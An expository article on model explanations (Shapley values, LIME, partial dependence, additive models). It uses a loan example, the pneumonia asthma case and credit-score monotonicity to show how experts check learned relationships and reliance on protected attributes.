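# Using explanations to check what a model has learned and whether it relies on protected attributes

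## What explanations of a model show, and the two questions put to them

A predictive model is a rule that a computer has learned from past cases and uses to forecast an outcome in a new case, such as whether a patient will survive pneumonia or a borrower will repay a loan. Each fact the model uses about a case is called a feature. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card. Others combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and reading them line by line doesn't show why the model rated one applicant riskier than another. Researchers have therefore built tools that describe how a model's predictions depend on its features, and they call these descriptions explanations.

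People who build or approve models use explanations to check whether a model has learned relationships that experts already know, such as risk rising with age, and whether it relies on race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Both checks depend on what an explanation measures, which a small example is enough to show.

### One loan applicant, three features

Take a lender that forecasts default from late payments over the past two years, yearly income in thousands of dollars, and years in the current job. Its model (the numbers are invented) multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, which makes it a linear model:

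risk of default in % = 20 + 4 × late payments − 0.2 × income − 0.5 × years in job

The applicant has three late payments, earns $40,000 and started her job two years ago. Her predicted risk is 20 + 12 − 8 − 1 = 23%. The averages across all the lender's applicants are one late payment, $50,000 in earnings and six years in the job. Because the model is linear, its average prediction equals its prediction for these averages, which is 20 + 4 − 10 − 3 = 11%. An explanation of her score has to account for the difference of 12 percentage points.

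A feature attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to a prediction, or to the model's predictions overall. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods for explaining single predictions share one form, a base value plus one attribution per feature:

f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for case x, p is the number of features, φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, and φ₀ is the starting value before any feature is included.

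Molnar's *Shapley Values*, a textbook chapter, defines a feature's contribution φⱼ in a linear model as its effect, weight times value, minus its mean effect. The contribution therefore depends on how far the feature's value is from the average. Without subtracting the mean, income would get −8 points, as if the applicant's pay counted in her favour, though she earns less than the average applicant.

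The Shapley value gives the same correction, but derives it from a general principle that also applies to models with no weights to read off. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. For a model, the players are the feature values and the payout is the prediction minus the average prediction. Molnar pictures the feature values entering a room in random order. Each one changes the prediction based on those already in the room, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

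In symbols, let S be the set of features already in the room and s their number. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in S keep the applicant's values while the rest vary as they do among all applicants. Then

φⱼ = sum, over every S without j, of [ s! (p − s − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features there are six orders, so a given feature comes first in a third of them, last in another third, and second after a particular other feature in a sixth.

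For a linear model with independent features this sum collapses. Write bⱼ for the weight of feature j and mⱼ for its mean. While feature j is outside the room, it varies over the population and adds bⱼmⱼ on average. Once it enters, it adds bⱼxⱼ. Nothing else moves: the model has no terms that combine features, and independence means that fixing one feature leaves the means of the others where they were. So the change is bⱼxⱼ − bⱼmⱼ for every S. The fractions add up to 1, which leaves

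φⱼ = bⱼ × (xⱼ − mⱼ)

| Feature | Weight (b) | Applicant (x) | Mean (m) | b × (x − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 4 | 3 | 1 | +8 |
| Income, $ thousand | −0.2 | 40 | 50 | +2 |
| Years in job | −0.5 | 2 | 6 | +2 |

The attributions add up to 12 points, the difference between 11% and 23%. (For the linear case, Lundberg and Lee give the model's constant, 20 in this example, as the base value, but Molnar's derivation shows that the sum works only with the mean prediction, 11.) If features are correlated, as income and years in a job probably are, the independence assumption fails and the attributions depend on how the analyst handles the correlation.

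Averaging over orders matters when features interact. Suppose the lender adds 6 points for anyone with at least two late payments and less than three years in the job. The applicant's risk is now 29%. For simplicity, the comparison is with a single typical applicant, who has the average values and a risk of 11%. If late payments are added before years in job, the 6 points appear only when years in job is added, so that feature gets all of them. In the opposite order, late payments get them. Averaging gives 3 to each, so late payments end up with 11 points, years in job with 5 and income with 2. If the applicant had one late payment instead of three, her risk would fall by 14 points, not the 11 attributed to late payments, because all 6 extra points would go. Molnar warns against a related mistake, which is to read a Shapley value as the change in the prediction if the feature were removed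 from the model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties: they add up to the prediction, they are zero for a missing feature, and they never shrink for a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes. They are unique only for a given v, and v depends on the comparison group. If everyone in that group has three late payments, the applicant's own late payments contribute exactly 0, because she no longer differs from the mean. Molnar shows the same effect with a model that predicts the sex of penguins. Body weight became the main reason for one bird's low probability of being female only after he restricted the comparison to its own species.

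Shapley values can also take a long time to compute exactly, because the number of sets S doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at thirty. Software therefore usually estimates them from a sample of orders or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to simplify the calculation.

### From one number to a curve

An attribution of +8 for three late payments leaves open what the model does with two, or with six. A feature shape fills that in: it is a curve that gives the feature's contribution at every value it can take. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, write the whole explanation as a sum of such curves,

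F(x) ≈ h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

where hⱼ is the shape of feature j. Reading one point off the curve gives back an attribution for one case. In the lender's linear model the shape for late payments is a straight line through −4, 0, +4 and +8 at zero, one, two and three late payments. Now imagine a rival model whose curve also reaches +8 at three but then sinks to +2 at six. The applicant gets the same attribution from both. In the rival model, though, a fourth late payment would lower her predicted risk, and only the curve reveals it.

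Partial dependence is a way to draw a curve for any model, readable or not. Hall's *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), which follows Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001) here, describes the recipe: set one feature to the same value for everyone, leave all the other features alone, run the model on every case, and average the outputs. For a value c of feature j and n cases,

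PDⱼ(c) = (1/n) × sum, over all cases, of f(the case with feature j set to c)

When late payments are set to zero for all of the lender's applicants, the average prediction is 7%. When they are set to one, two and three, it is 11%, 15% and 19%. Subtracting the mean prediction of 11% from these averages gives the feature shape from the last paragraph, as it must for a linear model.

For other models, the average can hide differences between applicants. If each late payment raised the risk by 4 points for half the applicants and lowered it by 4 for the other half, the partial dependence curve would be flat. Hall therefore recommends plotting it with individual curves, which each show how the prediction for one applicant changes with the feature. Where the individual curves fan out or cross, features are interacting. He also cautions about strongly correlated features, because setting one to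 a constant can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years in the same job.

### A simple model around one prediction

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is another way to compute an attribution. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) start from a single case and generate many altered copies of it, by deleting words at random from a text or varying a loan applicant's features. They run every copy through the original model and record the output. They weight each copy by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the real case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so closer copies count more. They then fit a linear model to these weighted outputs, using only a few features so that a person can understand it. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g) + Ω(g), where L is the weighted squared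 difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Around the loan applicant, LIME would approximately recover the lender's own weights of 4, −0.2 and −0.5. With the surcharge in the model, the coefficients would depend on σ, because a narrow neighbourhood may not include the point where the surcharge begins.

The stand-in can also fit badly. In a simulation by Hall, a linear LIME model accounted for 72% of the variation in the original model's outputs around a low-risk case, 57% around a median case and only 40% around a high-risk one. At the median case, the two models' predictions were 0.30 and 0.47. How closely an explanation reproduces the behaviour of the model it explains is called its fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for fidelity only near one case, and they point out that a feature can matter there but not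 for the model as a whole, or the reverse.

### One prediction or the whole model, built in or added afterwards

LIME and Shapley values explain a single prediction, so researchers call these explanations local. Feature shapes and partial dependence curves are global because they describe how the model behaves across all cases. Analysts often average the absolute sizes of local attributions over many cases to produce a global ranking of features by importance, but this ranking does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. A loan officer who has to justify one refusal needs a local explanation. Someone deciding whether to approve the model has more reason to look at global explanations, though a reviewer can also examine a sample of explained cases, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest.

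Explanations also differ in where they come from. The lender's model is readable by design, since its weights are both the model and the explanation. The same is true of a generalized additive model, whose score is the sum of one curve per feature. The curves can take whatever shape fits the data, and anyone who looks at them sees the model itself. A large neural network cannot be read this way, so analysts add an explanation afterwards. Because that explanation is separate from the model, they need to measure how accurately it describes the model.

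Tan and colleagues measured how closely explanations matched a network's output. They trained neural networks on several datasets, trained additive models to imitate the networks' outputs, and compared the resulting curves with those from other methods. On the same loan-scoring network, the imitating curves had a typical error of about 1.7 points, compared with about 3.9 for summed partial dependence curves and 4.8 for a global version of Shapley values. Someone who saw only one set of curves, without the error figure, could not tell how far to trust them as a description of the network.

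### The two questions

Doctors, credit experts and engineers tend to ask whether the relationships in the model match what they know. For most features in the lender's model, they could say which way the prediction should move as the feature rises. It should go up with late payments and down with income, for example. They can then check whether a feature's curve moves in the expected direction. (A stricter standard requires the model to be monotonic, meaning that the prediction never moves in the opposite direction.) They can also use prior knowledge to spot a feature that should not matter at all. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME put much of the weight on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word occurred in 22%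 of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The test score did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same headers.

A mismatch may mean that the model has learned an accidental pattern in the data, or that the data record something true that the experts had not considered. The mismatch alone does not show which explanation is correct.

The other question is whether the model relies on a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law or a policy forbids discrimination. For US credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. The Bureau's commentary allows a statistically sound scoring system to include age, as long as the system does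 not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The commentary allows none of the others as a variable.

The commentary rules out direct use, where the protected attribute is an input and changing it alone changes the prediction. Suppose the lender added sex to its model with a weight of 1.5 for women. Changing only the applicant's recorded sex would move her risk by 1.5 points. Her Shapley value for sex would be smaller, because it compares her with the average applicant and not with a man. If half of all applicants are women, it would be 1.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

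Leaving a protected attribute out of a model prevents direct use, but the model can still depend on the attribute through proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about it. Suppose that women in the lender's pool have spent an average of five years in their jobs and men seven, and that the sexes do not differ in income or late payments. The original model has no field for sex, but it still gives women an average risk 1 point higher than men, entirely because of the difference in years in job. Reliance covers both direct use and dependence through proxies, so it helps to specify which one is meant each time.

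Lawyers sometimes use the word "proxy" more narrowly. Under its April 2026 rule, the CFPB treats a neutral criterion as discrimination only where someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. Regulation B had previously recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The Supreme Court has accepted claims of that kind in employment and housing law but has never decided whether they are allowed in credit. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the new rule in federal court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. None of this changes the statistical meaning of a proxy, because years in job carries the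 same information about sex whatever the lender intended.

The 1-point gap between women and men is a group disparity, a difference between groups in scores, decisions or errors. Because Shapley values add up to the prediction, analysts can split a gap in average scores into one piece per feature:

gap in average score = sum, over all features, of the gap in average φⱼ

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the software that implements Lundberg and Lee's method, does this with 10,000 simulated borrowers. The model uses job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Men and women in the simulation default equally often, but the training data record defaults for only 30% of the women, against 40% of the men. The trained model nevertheless shows no significant gap between the sexes, because none of its four features carries the information about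 sex it would need to reproduce the error. The tutorial then adds a "Brand X purchase score", calculated as sex plus random noise. A gap appears, and the Shapley values attribute it to the purchase score.

In a further run, women's job histories are under-recorded too, which raises their predicted risk while the missing defaults lower it. The average gap disappears, but splitting it by feature still shows two sizeable contributions of opposite sign. A model can thus rely on sex through proxies while the group disparity in its average scores is close to zero. When the tutorial finally adds sex as an input, the purchase score's entire contribution shifts to sex because the model now uses sex directly instead of through that proxy, while job history's contribution doesn't change.

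### Three fairness measures

The size of a disparity depends on what is compared. Three measures recur in audits: statistical parity (equal selection rates), equalized odds (equal error rates), and calibration. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists the first two and discusses calibration alongside them.

| Measure | What must be equal | Example that passes |
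|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of each group that gets the favourable decision | The lender approves 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men |
| Equal error rates | The share of wrong decisions among people with the same true outcome | It refuses 10% of the women and 10% of the men who would have repaid, and approves 20% of the women and 20% of the men who go on to default |
| Calibration within groups | The real frequency behind a given score | Of 100 women and 100 men with a predicted risk of 20%, 20 in each group default |

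When the outcome occurs at different rates in the two groups, the three generally cannot all hold at once. Suppose 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men would default, and the lender has exactly the error rates in the table. It refuses 24 women, 8 of the 80 who would repay and 16 of the 20 who would not. It refuses 38 men, 6 of the 60 who would repay and 32 of the 40 who would not. The error rates are equal, but the approval rates are 76% for women and 62% for men. A refusal is also weaker evidence of default for women, since two thirds of the refused women would have defaulted, compared with 84% of the refused men. Choosing a measure means choosing which of these inequalities to accept, and that choice cannot be derived from the data. In real lending, nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the error rates themselves have to be estimated.

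None of the three measures uses features. They need only the scores or decisions, the groups and, for error rates and calibration, the true outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard show what the measures can miss with an example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, which satisfies equal selection rates, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

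## Pneumonia risk: a readable model that says asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care costs less and is safer for people who don't need a hospital bed.

Neural networks were the most accurate models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression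 instead.

The reason was a rule learned by a third program, which was less accurate than the networks but produced readable if-then statements. The rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

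The doctors inferred this explanation. None of the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed records treatment, so a model trained on it cannot separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care that asthmatics received. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept such patients alive. Measuring accuracy on test patients did not reveal the problem, because asthmatics in the test set had received the same care.

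The team knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might predict a lower risk for them without anyone noticing. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that the team could set to zero or make positive.

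### Building a model out of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalized additive model. It covers 14,199 adults, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and its features come from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. Besides the usual curve for each feature, their model has a few terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) + sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

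A model of this kind is now usually called an explainable boosting machine, after the software that trains it. Amsterdam later built one to screen welfare applications. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe the training procedure. The model starts as a constant, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. The program then fits a small decision tree, with at most three end points, to the remaining errors, using a single feature such as age. It adds 1% of the tree's output to the model and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features up to 5,000 times. Since each tree uses only one feature, adding up all the trees for age gives one curve for age.

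Next, the program tests every pair of features against the remaining errors and gives the most useful pairs a joint term, shown as a heat map. Finally, it shifts every term so that its average over the training data is zero, and moves the difference into β₀. Without this step, many different sets of curves would produce identical predictions, and a statement such as "age adds 0.3" would have no definite meaning.

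For pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues used 56 terms: the 46 single features and the 10 pairs of features they kept from 1,035 possible pairs. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data, partly to draw error bars around each curve. The last column of the table is for a second task, predicting which patients return to hospital within 30 days.

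| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The gaps in the pneumonia results are small, and with roughly 470 deaths among the test patients, some may be due to chance. The table does support the weaker claim that the readable model lost almost no accuracy on these two tasks. The table contains no neural network, but Caruana describes the new model as equal to the best networks of the 1990s. Much of the new model's lead over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. Doctors had divided age and other continuous features into brackets for the regression, and when Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on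 the same brackets, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Reading the curves as a doctor would

The height of each curve is in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. The average risk of 10.86% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.11. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1 point, which moves a patient at average risk to −1.11. Converting back with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), where score is the total log-odds, gives a risk of 25%. One point always multiplies the odds by 2.72, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting risk. It raises a 1% risk to 2.7% and a 50% risk to 73%.

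Forgetting the starting risk produces large errors. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the age curve from a pneumonia model and asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old. GPT-4 found the right value on the curve, 0.29, but converted it to a probability without including the starting risk and answered 57.2%. The paper calls this answer correct, but including the starting risk gives about 14%.

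In the 2015 model, the age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. For a patient otherwise at average risk, that rise takes the predicted risk of death from 8.5% to 14.7%. A doctor would expect risk to rise with age, but the small jumps at 67 and 86 and the fall after 100 are less obvious. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance. The jump at 86 might reflect doctors treating the very old differently, or it might be an accident of training, since the error bars are wider there. They think the fall after 100 is probably not real, because very few patients were that old.

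**Blood urea nitrogen**, a waste product that the kidneys clear, is low-risk below 30 and high-risk from 50 to 200. That fits medical knowledge, since a raised level can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. But most patients have a value of 0, which means nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. Their risk is below average, presumably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well.

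Asthma lowers the predicted risk, as it did in the 1990s. So do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. The old rule learner produced no rules about chest pain, but Caruana believes the neural networks had learned the chest pain pattern too. If so, the team was right to worry about hidden problems.

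The **heart-rate** curve shows high risk at very low rates (10 to 30 beats a minute) and at very high ones (125 to 200), with a featureless stretch from 40 to 120. The researchers found no patient in the data with a recorded rate in that stretch. Staff had apparently regarded all such rates as normal and entered 0, the value for 91% of patients. If a hospital used this model with a monitor that reported 80 beats a minute, the prediction would depend on a part of the curve with no data behind it.

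One heat map shows that risk falls with age among patients with cancer but rises with age among patients without it. *dnamite* (2025), a description of software for additive models, points out that a feature's own curve no longer shows its whole contribution once the feature also appears in a pair. A reviewer who reads only the single curves of such a model can therefore miss a reversal in a subgroup.

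### What a mismatch can mean

Several of these curves contradict what a doctor would expect, for different reasons. The fall in risk after 100 is most likely a model error caused by too few cases. The gap in the heart-rate curve is an artefact of how staff filled in records. The asthma pattern is true of the patients in the data but wrong for the intended use.

| What the mismatch is | Example | How to find out |
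|---|---|---|
| Model error | Risk falls after age 100 | Count the patients there, look at the error bars, retrain on other samples |
| Data artefact | No heart rates between 40 and 120 | Plot the raw values and ask how staff recorded them |
| True pattern, wrong for the use | Asthma lowers risk | Ask what happened to these patients between the prediction and the outcome |

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used for. An insurer estimating its costs needs to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get. Asthmatics do die less often under that care, so the curve is accurate for the insurer, which should leave it unchanged. A triage nurse needs to know what would happen to a patient who did not get a hospital bed. The dataset can't show this for asthmatics because, if the doctors' account is right, hardly any of them went without treatment.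 Using the curve for triage would therefore be dangerous.

The categories can be hard to apply. Retraining would show whether the jump at 86 persists, but even if it does, it could still come from the way doctors treat people over 85 or from a feature missing from the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves for some of the other features.

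Hsiao and colleagues trained an explainable boosting machine on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict lateral spreading, in which wet ground slides sideways. Engineers expect shallow groundwater to make this more likely, but the model's curve fell below zero where the water was less than 0.7 metres down, which means that such shallow water lowered the predicted risk. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and the ground had spread at two of them. The researchers suspect that soil type, which wasn't among the model's inputs, protected the other 19. If so, the curve reflects both a small sample and a real effect of soil type that the model attributed to groundwater depth.

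### Deleting and redrawing a term

An expert can quickly correct the asthma effect in an additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or editing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting a term doesn't change the average score, because every term averages zero. Any pairwise term that includes asthma also needs to be deleted or edited.

Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he recommends leaving suspect features in, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and editing it afterwards. If asthma is missing during training, features that go with it, such as wheezing, can absorb part of its effect and become proxies. Keeping it in collects more of the effect in one curve, where an expert can find it.

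Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer for such edits and used it on this pneumonia model with a physician. They deleted the asthma term, which gives asthmatics average risk. They call this edit conservative, because the risk should arguably be higher, and say that further experiments are needed. They also replaced the jump in risk in patients' late eighties with a gradual rise from age 81 to 87, and raised the curve after age 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. The last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000. It affected 28 patients, disproportionately women, and led the model to misclassify two survivors.

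Some edits require choosing which kind of mistake to prefer. In a model of sepsis in children, Wang and colleagues found that the predicted risk fell at extremely low blood pressures. Many of those readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician raised the predicted risk there anyway, preferring a false alarm to a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, where the same curve might need the opposite edit.

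Experts also disagree about which patterns to edit. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five of them found this sensible, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still flattened the curve, one because lenders should not "punish people with no debt". Another declined to change it without consulting finance experts. One participant worried that whoever controls the model "can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer records every edit and lets users reverse it, but it can't determine whether an edit corrects the model or adds a prejudice.

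The Christchurch engineers changed more of their model than anyone had changed in the pneumonia model, and their edits reduced its performance more. They fitted smooth curves that only rise or only fall to the parts of the groundwater and shaking curves that they trusted, turned distance from the river into a step, and overwrote the cells in three heat maps that departed most from the new curves. AUC on the test sites fell from 0.88 to 0.80, and false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of all sites. The edited model was wrong about one site close to the river that the original had classified correctly, where the ground had shaken hard but had not spread. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original was right for the wrong physical reason.

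That may be so, but the edit only removed a misleading substitute for soil type, without adding the missing soil data. The edited model might do better in another city with different soils, but all the test sites came from the same earthquake, so it would have to be tested there to find out. Expert review works only where experts have an expectation to compare with the curve. The researchers had no clear physical expectation about elevation, so they did not edit the original model's most influential term, which combines elevation with shaking.

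Other recent projects use experts differently. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an AI agent builds the model. After each round, clinicians and data scientists review the factors it has learned and the patients it got wrong, then change the agent's instructions for the next round. The experts don't edit the model's curves directly, so a correction takes effect only if the model still reflects it after another round of training.

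### Reviewing four thousand terms

A doctor can look through 56 graphs in an afternoon. The readmission model in the 2015 paper has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, so a reviewer would need 74 hours at one minute per graph. The model remained accurate at that size, but its readability is harder to judge. Caruana and colleagues presented three patients, each with the six terms that raised that patient's risk most, and did not try to examine the whole model.

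The first patient, with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, had been admitted to hospital 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The second patient's predicted risk was also 93%, and all six terms were drugs, mostly for chemotherapy or its side effects. Together they added 1.54 points, multiplying the odds of readmission by 4.7. A doctor can make sense of both lists quickly. According to the paper, fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient.

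These lists would not have revealed the asthma problem, though, because asthma *lowered* the predicted risk and would have been at the opposite end of the ranking from the six terms shown. A feature that matters greatly to a small group can also rank low when terms are sorted by overall importance. A reviewer who can't read every term should at least look at the ones that lower risk most, starting with known risk factors.

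Language models are another way to review thousands of graphs, since an additive model can be checked one term at a time. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted curves to text and gave them to GPT-4. It recognised 11 of 12 monotonic curves but also labelled 9 of 50 others monotonic, though most of those 9 were nearly monotonic. In the pneumonia model, it flagged a fall in risk at high levels of creatinine, another kidney measure, and suggested sparse data or more aggressive treatment as possible causes. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

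A much stronger test came in November 2026. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on 25 features from a large stroke trial. Two were explainable boosting machines, and the others were logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks. They then made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw: a patient group with its risk set too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in risk with no medical basis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times by submitting invented patients and reading the predictions, without access to the models' internals.

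It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and in 68 of those it listed the flaw first. All three misses concerned the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but it had been designed around the three kinds of flaw and included a list of known risk factors. (The prompt for GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of problem, so the result may not carry over to flaws that nobody has thought of.)

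The language model also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they were real but tiny. A typical one was a step of 0.15 log-odds in a tree-based model, enough to move a risk of 20% to 22.5%. Explainable boosting machines had the most reports, 22.5 per audit against 1.5 for logistic regression, because their curves consist of steps. A model that is easy to inspect can still be slow to review if every small step looks like a finding.

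Liu and Yang then tested whether surprising patterns in the unflawed models also held for patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 relationships that GPT-6 Astra had listed as unexpected, 11% did, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Checking them first on the training data raised the share to 33%, about the same as for an ordinary statistical search. On this evidence, most surprising patterns in a flexible model are noise, and the asthma rule was unusual in being both surprising and true.

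### Readable models or added explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for readable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an added explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere, and a reader doesn't know where. She also argues that with tables of meaningful features, a readable model can usually be made to predict about as well, so people don't have to accept this risk for the sake of accuracy.

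The evidence on accuracy mostly supports her. In the stroke study, all eight unflawed models, both logistic regressions and neural networks, had an AUC between 0.789 and 0.794. Christchurch is a counterexample, because a black-box model of boosted trees reached 0.92 there and the explainable boosting machine reached 0.88. Someone deciding which streets to evacuate might reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

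People who explain black boxes usually put performance first. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* advises clinical researchers to choose the model whose probabilities are most accurate and most useful for decisions, and then to interpret it with Shapley values or LIME. Interpreting the model afterward would have been enough to expose the asthma pattern, since the 1990s team could have compared the network's partial dependence with and without asthma. In Christchurch, Shapley values likewise showed that strong shaking often made two black-box models less likely to predict spreading.

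Hsiao and colleagues object that such methods reveal a wrong relationship without correcting it. A developer can still retrain the model. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, for example, describes a boosted-tree model with monotonic constraints, training rules that stop its predicted risk from falling as blood urea nitrogen or creatinine rises. But the developer can't edit one relationship by hand and know that the rest of the model has stayed the same.

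The harder part of Rudin's argument concerns patterns that nobody thinks to look for, which are also why the 1990s team gave up on its neural networks. The stroke audits give some measure of this risk. GPT-6 Astra wrote a simplified formula for each model it examined. The formula's predictions differed from the model's by an average of 0.085 log-odds for the explainable boosting machines and 0.27 for the neural networks. The second figure is as large as the entire benefit of being under 50 in the pneumonia model. The audits caught nearly all of the planted flaws, which were larger than these differences, but the formulas could miss a harmful pattern that was smaller or affected only a few patients. The formulas were also long, with a median of 128 terms, so they were no easier to read than the pneumonia model's 56 graphs.

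Many hospitals buy a model that only returns predictions, but an outside audit can still work without the vendor's cooperation. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained a network on simulated brain haemorrhage records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying relatives home. GPT-6 Astra found the group with the falsely low risk in all six audits in which it could run calculations, and it did as well with predictions alone as with the network's internal weights.

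## Credit scores: checking sixteen expected directions

Credit analysts sometimes start with a written list of the patterns they expect, whereas the doctors who read the pneumonia curves had to decide for themselves which patterns looked odd. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score in the United States, released data on past applicants for a contest in explainable machine learning. It encouraged contestants to build models in which, for each of 16 features, the predicted risk could only rise or only fall as the feature increased.

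The directions also matter to applicants, because US lenders must tell people why they were refused credit, and those people may treat the reasons as advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that such reasons can mislead unless the lender has imposed monotonic constraints on the model. Without them, an applicant could improve on the named feature and end up with a worse score.

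### What it means for a score to be monotonic

A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, while everything else about the applicant stays the same, never moves the prediction the wrong way. For a feature that should raise the risk, such as late payments,

f(xⱼ, rest) ≤ f(xⱼ*, rest) whenever xⱼ ≤ xⱼ*, for every possible value of the rest

where "rest" stands for all the applicant's other features. For a feature that should lower the risk, the first inequality turns round. Flat stretches are allowed. The demanding part is "every possible value of the rest", because a single applicant whose risk falls with an extra late payment is enough to break the rule. If the model's output is smooth, the equivalent test is that its slope in feature j is never negative anywhere.

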